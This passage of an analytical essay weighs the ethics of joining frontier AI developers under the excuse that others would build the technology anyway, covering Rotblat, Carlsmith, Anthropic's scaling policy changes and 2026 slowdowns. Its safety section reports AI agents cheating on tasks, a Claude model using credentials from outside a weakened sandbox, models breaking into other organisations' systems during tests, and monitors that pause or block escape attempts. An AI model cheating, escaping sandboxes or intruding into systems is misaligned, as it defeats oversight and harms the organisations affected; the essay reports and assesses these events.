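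Full replacement means that the same harm happens at the same time whoever does the work. If taking the job also has no side effects, Glover would excuse the person who takes it, while Williams would still ask whose act it was. Full replacement is probably rare, because employers usually need time to find someone else and the substitute works differently.

With partial replacement, one person's refusal delays or reduces the harm. Suppose a chemical weapon will kill 1,000 people a year once an army has it, and a chemist's refusal would delay the project by three months. Even though someone else would do the work, the chemist causes about 250 extra deaths by accepting the job. But if the replacement would need a year less than the chemist to finish the work, refusing makes the weapon available nine months earlier and causes about 750 extra deaths. The strength of the excuse that others would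 do it anyway therefore depends on how accurately one can estimate the effect of refusing. For an AI company, that estimate is the entry calculation.

### When every developer cites the others

Developers make a mutual excuse when each says it is building a technology only because the others are. Each may be right about its rivals, but the technology is coming because of what they are all doing together.

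If there are only two developers, and each sincerely says it takes part only because the other would anyway, either could end the race by visibly stopping, so each one's choice matters a great deal. If one of them would carry on regardless, its excuse is false. With three or more, the others would still be racing one another after one stopped, so each can truthfully say that stopping alone would not end the race.

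The excuse that others would do it anyway still doesn't clear developers. Parfit holds that people may not have done enough even if their own act has the best available consequences. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and if they could persuade the group to do so, they ought to. Developers who rely on the mutual excuse have already said they would stop if the others did, so they have little reason not to promise this publicly, accept inspection and support a law that binds them all. A company undermines its own excuse if it cites its rivals while lobbying against limits on all of them.

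This makes the mutual excuse the hardest to defend. George cannot change the mind of the rival he points to, but the developers help to sustain the behaviour they use as an excuse.

As in Grace's game, rivals may race only because each expects the other to. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a similar example with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the other country goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. If extinction is assigned a value of zero, rushing is then better only if you value a world led by your country more than 1.8 times as much as a shared one.

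The excuse that others would do it anyway is much stronger if one developer would race no matter what others did. Carlsmith thinks some would, because they don't believe in the danger or because they want other things more. But several leaders of the AI race now say publicly that they favour slowing down. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Such statements are easy to make, but they leave rivals less able to claim that nobody else would cooperate.

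### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944, at Los Alamos, he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort, and he left that December. By his own account, he had also heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience before the bomb was ready.

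Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb. It also had few of the side effects that Glover hoped for. Security officers suspected Rotblat of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his reasons could not influence them.

Some who stayed tried to use their position to influence policy on the bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to plan for international control of atomic weapons, and Churchill came to distrust him. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who probably never saw it. Meanwhile, a scientific panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

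Neither leaving nor staying prevented the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both choices may have done more good later. Scientists from the project helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946, and their work on the bomb gave them authority. Rotblat, who had left the project, helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences.

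The clearest difference is that Rotblat noticed when his reason for taking part had gone. Robert Wilson, a physicist who had organised a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's consequences, later said he could not understand why he hadn't walked away when Germany was defeated. People who join a dangerous project for a particular reason, including the AI employees who stayed when colleagues resigned in 2026, can guard against staying after that reason has gone by deciding beforehand what would make them leave.

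### The argument over joining an AI company

Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in causing this. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the medical, economic and similar benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He recognises that people can abuse this reasoning, for example by adding "I want to be part of the action".

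His case for working at Anthropic doesn't depend entirely on the company doing more good than harm. He accepts that employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so working for a harmful organisation is usually harmful. But one person's work can still do good there, and he thinks this is true of safety researchers he knows at organisations he trusts less than Anthropic. Whether such work is morally permissible is a separate question, which he answers largely from intuition. This is the weakest part of his argument, because his critics have the opposite intuition.

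Some critics in online debates hold that nobody may build a technology that could well kill everyone, whatever others do. They argue that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not join in with a method that is slightly less likely to work. Part of their defence is that people are bad at predicting the consequences of their actions, so they get better results by following firm rules, especially when the stakes are high. These critics also don't excuse staff who never touch the dangerous work, just as they wouldn't excuse an official who only did the paperwork for a genocide.

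Defenders of joining reply that supporters of such a rule have to explain why it applies when abstaining changes nothing. If you don't murder someone, that person normally lives, but if one company stops, another may build the same system. Most people also accept exceptions to similar rules. For example, few want a democracy to give up its nuclear weapons while other countries keep theirs, even though keeping them risks catastrophe.

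Critics could answer that abstaining would change a great deal, because a company that gave up billions of dollars for fear of causing extinction would alarm the public and its rivals' employees. That is plausible, but it is an argument from consequences, and it fails if the shock would be small. Critics could also answer that nobody would build the technology if every developer followed the rule of abstaining. Carlsmith responds that some developers plan to go ahead regardless, so his own restraint can't substitute for theirs.

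Critics can also say, with Williams, that it matters who does the killing. This explains why the rule applies even when abstaining changes nothing, but it is open to Glover's complaint about the onion. If joining lowered everyone's risk, a company that stayed out would be keeping its hands clean while leaving others in more danger. The rule is more convincing when nobody can be sure that joining would lower the risk. Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, but no AI company knows nearly as much about what will happen if it stays out.

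### The consent of those at risk

Some defenders of taking part compare it to a dangerous operation on a dying patient, which can be right even though it might kill the patient. Critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. The captives in Jim's case also consent, since they understand the captain's offer and beg Jim to accept it. But nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence.

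Imposing a risk on people can't require everyone's consent, because one person could then ground every airliner that might crash into a house. Societies usually let elected governments decide which risks some people may impose on others. Carlsmith wants something similar for AI, a law that bars a company from proceeding unless a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. But a government can consent only on behalf of its own citizens, and an American company's mistake could kill people everywhere.

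A careful company can reply that its rivals already expose people to this risk, and that those people would agree to its joining if they knew it made them safer. This is a much better argument than claiming the technology is inevitable. However, the company itself estimates whether its joining makes people safer, and it stands to profit if the answer is yes. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* raised the same problem about employees, asking why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in a company whose models he might have to judge unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could afford for the shares to lose value, but he admitted that some risk of bias would remain.

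Carlsmith also believes that no private company, including the one he joined, should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. A person can consistently want a rule for everyone without following it alone. For example, someone can vote for higher taxes and still pay only what the law requires. But a person who thinks drunk driving should be illegal shouldn't drive drunk while it is still legal, because staying off the road protects people immediately. An AI company that stops protects people only to the extent that its rivals don't take its place.

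## What safety-minded AI developers have done

Several leading AI companies began with people who thought AI dangerous, so anyone can compare their record with the argument for taking part. If the argument is right, a careful developer should:

- build safer systems than its rivals do
- lead rivals to copy its practices
- help to bring about better laws
- slow down or stop when continuing would be too dangerous.

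### Companies founded on the same argument

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, whose founders also worried about advanced AI, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

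In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also feared that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

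This clause would have limited the harm that a careful company does by competing with another careful one. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and it has never announced that one qualified. In OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman still cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as protections against racing. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that leave out stepping aside for a rival. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

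Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company influences its rivals through published methods and recruitment, and shares analyses of risk that help the public oversee the whole industry. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that the approach works better for the company in the lead, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay there.

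People who distrusted one safety-minded developer have twice responded by founding another. They may have been right both times, but there are now three leading competitors when there might otherwise have been fewer.

### Safety compared with rivals

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

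| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Grok 4.7** | Musk's AI company | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

The figures only partly support the argument for taking part, because a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated far less than Grok did, but OpenAI's cheated less than Anthropic's, and one Google model cheated nearly eight times as often as another. Anthropic's models also vary. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from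 outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent.

Cheating on a task is also very different from causing a catastrophe, and a model may behave better when a task looks like a test. Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. If cheating rates were nevertheless a fair measure of danger, Anthropic would do no good by replacing OpenAI at the frontier but a lot of good by replacing Musk's company.

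Careful developers have also had serious incidents. This year, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately removed its models' normal cyber safeguards for the tests in which this happened, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced similar protections. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenAI system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Half an hour is a long time for software that can act in seconds. Anthropic's system automatically blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, and ends the task.

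Anthropic's clearest lead is in disclosure. In February 2026 it promised a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. In March, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic still writes these reports itself, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

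### What rivals copied

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) considers this a success of its "race to the top" strategy.

The timing is consistent with Anthropic's framework influencing other companies, but others also contributed to the idea and its adoption. Anthropic (2023) credited the approach to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. The British government was also asking companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Some of them would probably have done so without Anthropic, but it was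 presumably harder for them to call the idea impractical once a leading developer had gone first.

Filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons are a better test of a developer's commitment to safety than documents, because they cost money and sometimes block legitimate customers. Anthropic activated stronger filters in May 2025 and reports that some other companies have built similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's framework, believes the company would not have made its filters so robust without a published policy. The filters needed work from many departments that had other priorities.

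Weaker practices can spread in the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's later changes as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return.

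OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of each other's models in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close to an agreement on such testing. Such an agreement would be stronger evidence of a race to the top than similar policy documents, because competitors have a strong incentive to find each other's mistakes.

### What reached the law

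Voluntary frameworks have become legal requirements in three American states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

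Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that company frameworks helped shape the laws in California and New York and the European Union's rules. Karnofsky says this is because governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. This supports taking part, since an outside campaigner can't show that a safety measure is practical by using it while running an AI company.

It also limits what these laws achieve. They mostly require companies to write plans, follow them and report failures, and let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company its law covers.

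OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied differently. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred, and after legislators made some of them it wrote that the bill would probably do more good than harm. The next year it endorsed SB 53, a less strict bill. Karpf argues that Amodei calls only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. Williams and Freund argue, more mildly, that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should have pushed harder for strong rules than it had by March 2026. Amodei's November proposals, which would let the government block dangerous training, partly address their criticism.

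### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to levels of danger, much as laboratories do with pathogens. It placed the models of that time at the second level because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would have to protect such a model against theft before training it, and could release it only if experts had tried to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe. The company committed to "pause the scaling" or delay release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

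Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to its policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy, which the company was adopting unilaterally.

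Anthropic withdrew this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic had also found its danger levels hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

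Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has built, or is about to build, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon.
- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic does not yet match them.

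One of Anthropic's promises to delay applies only if it has a lead, and the other only if every rival is careful. Neither applies in a close race against a reckless developer, which is the situation Anthropic uses to justify taking part. If every leading developer adopted the same rules, each would have to match the precautions of careful rivals, but none would have to take them first. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It already had that freedom, and the clarification adds no commitment that would limit its freedom to continue.

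Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thinks the change is an improvement. He never expected these policies to produce a voluntary pause, and thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see one as an opportunity. He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm the public, because a company may be unable to show its models are safe long before it can prove they are dangerous. He argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement, because staff knew that declaring a model too dangerous could badly damage the company and so felt enormous pressure to conclude that it was not. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals get more safety work done.

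Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect.

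The angriest critics object to how Anthropic presented its promise to pause. Some say that employees repeatedly told them it was binding, and that people chose careers partly because of it. They argue that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the policy whenever pausing becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

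The critics have the better case on this point. Anthropic had called the pause commitment the most notable part of its policy, so people had good reason to believe it. Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is also serious, but it applies to any safety rule with burdensome consequences. Governments usually deal with this problem by having someone independent decide whether the rule applies. Anthropic instead dropped the commitment to pause, before it had judged that any of its models required one.

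Other developers have dropped or missed promises too.

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | To give a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence (2023) | It dissolved the team in 2024, after both leaders left |
| **Google** | Not to develop AI for weapons (2018) | It dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| **Musk's xAI** | To publish a revised safety framework by May 2025 | It published one about three months late |

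OpenAI has also changed its stated purpose. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces the wording year by year and finds that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety. The change gives the board less to hold managers to, though it doesn't make a model more dangerous. The non-profit still controls the company, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment, reports that nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

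### Slowing down in 2026

After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, who had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Neither company stopped altogether. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August. The Next Web notes that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June and released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, four days later.

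According to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026 because of safety concerns, a decision it made in September. It probably gave up little, since Nolan had reported a few days earlier that the share sale was already slipping towards 2027. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale.

That month Anthropic also promised to admit the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed for the whole industry, and it has since begun working with some. The evaluators are supposed to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Karpf doubts that they can remain independent. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic can send its evaluators away. He adds that evaluators who earn much less than the engineers beside them will eventually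 apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators who are paid well by Anthropic's backers will depend on those backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron.

His comparison is a good argument for putting the evaluators under a public authority, but not for keeping them out in the meantime. Even evaluators with no power to stop a project can learn things that outsiders can't. How useful they are will depend on whether they can publish bad news without Anthropic's permission.

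In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Häggström calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping human control, these waits could delay that by a total of 84 days. He objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt it alone. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He is among those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position that Mowshowitz and Buterin have defended against the writer Scott Alexander.

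Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if progress by January is too slow (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*).

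The six-week delay is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will give up some speed for safety when nothing forces it to. The sacrifice is small, because customers keep all the current models. The delay is also somewhat at odds with the February reasoning, because if a lone pause helps less careful developers, a lone six-week delay does too, on a smaller scale. Anthropic presumably thinks it can spare six weeks, which leaves open how many more it could spare.

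A joint slowdown would avoid that problem but may be illegal. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under American competition law, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need an exemption from that law to coordinate their pace, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

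### Dissent from inside

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning publicly in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

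Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic partly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

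People who resign are not necessarily right, and a company that hires many worried people should expect some to leave. OpenAI has had more public departures of this kind. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to products. Coxon's criticism is still awkward for Anthropic because he described colleagues who take the danger seriously and race anyway, for the same reason Anthropic gives for existing.

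### A world without these companies

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI or Anthropic had never existed. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without their rivalry. That is plausible, but Anthropic's founders might instead have stayed at OpenAI and made its work faster or more careful.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google hurried to respond. So Anthropic didn't start the chatbot race, and holding Claude back delayed that race by a few months at most. The same events count against OpenAI, which began as a safer alternative to Google and ended up pushing Google to move faster. Anthropic has been a strong competitor since 2023, so its early restraint is weak evidence of its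 effect now.

Researchers could also check whether rivals adopted a safety measure soon after a careful company published it, and whether they used the same method. That would distinguish copying from a shared response to government pressure. Emails disclosed in lawsuits can show whether executives discussed a rival's safety practices or only its products. Testing every developer's models the same way for several years would show whether careless developers improve, as they would in a race to the top.

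Sacrifices are also informative, because a company that only wanted to look careful would avoid making large ones. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Outsiders could judge this better if the company published what it gave up in each decision and what it had expected to gain. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be much easier to check if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change its mind and let someone else decide whether that evidence existed.
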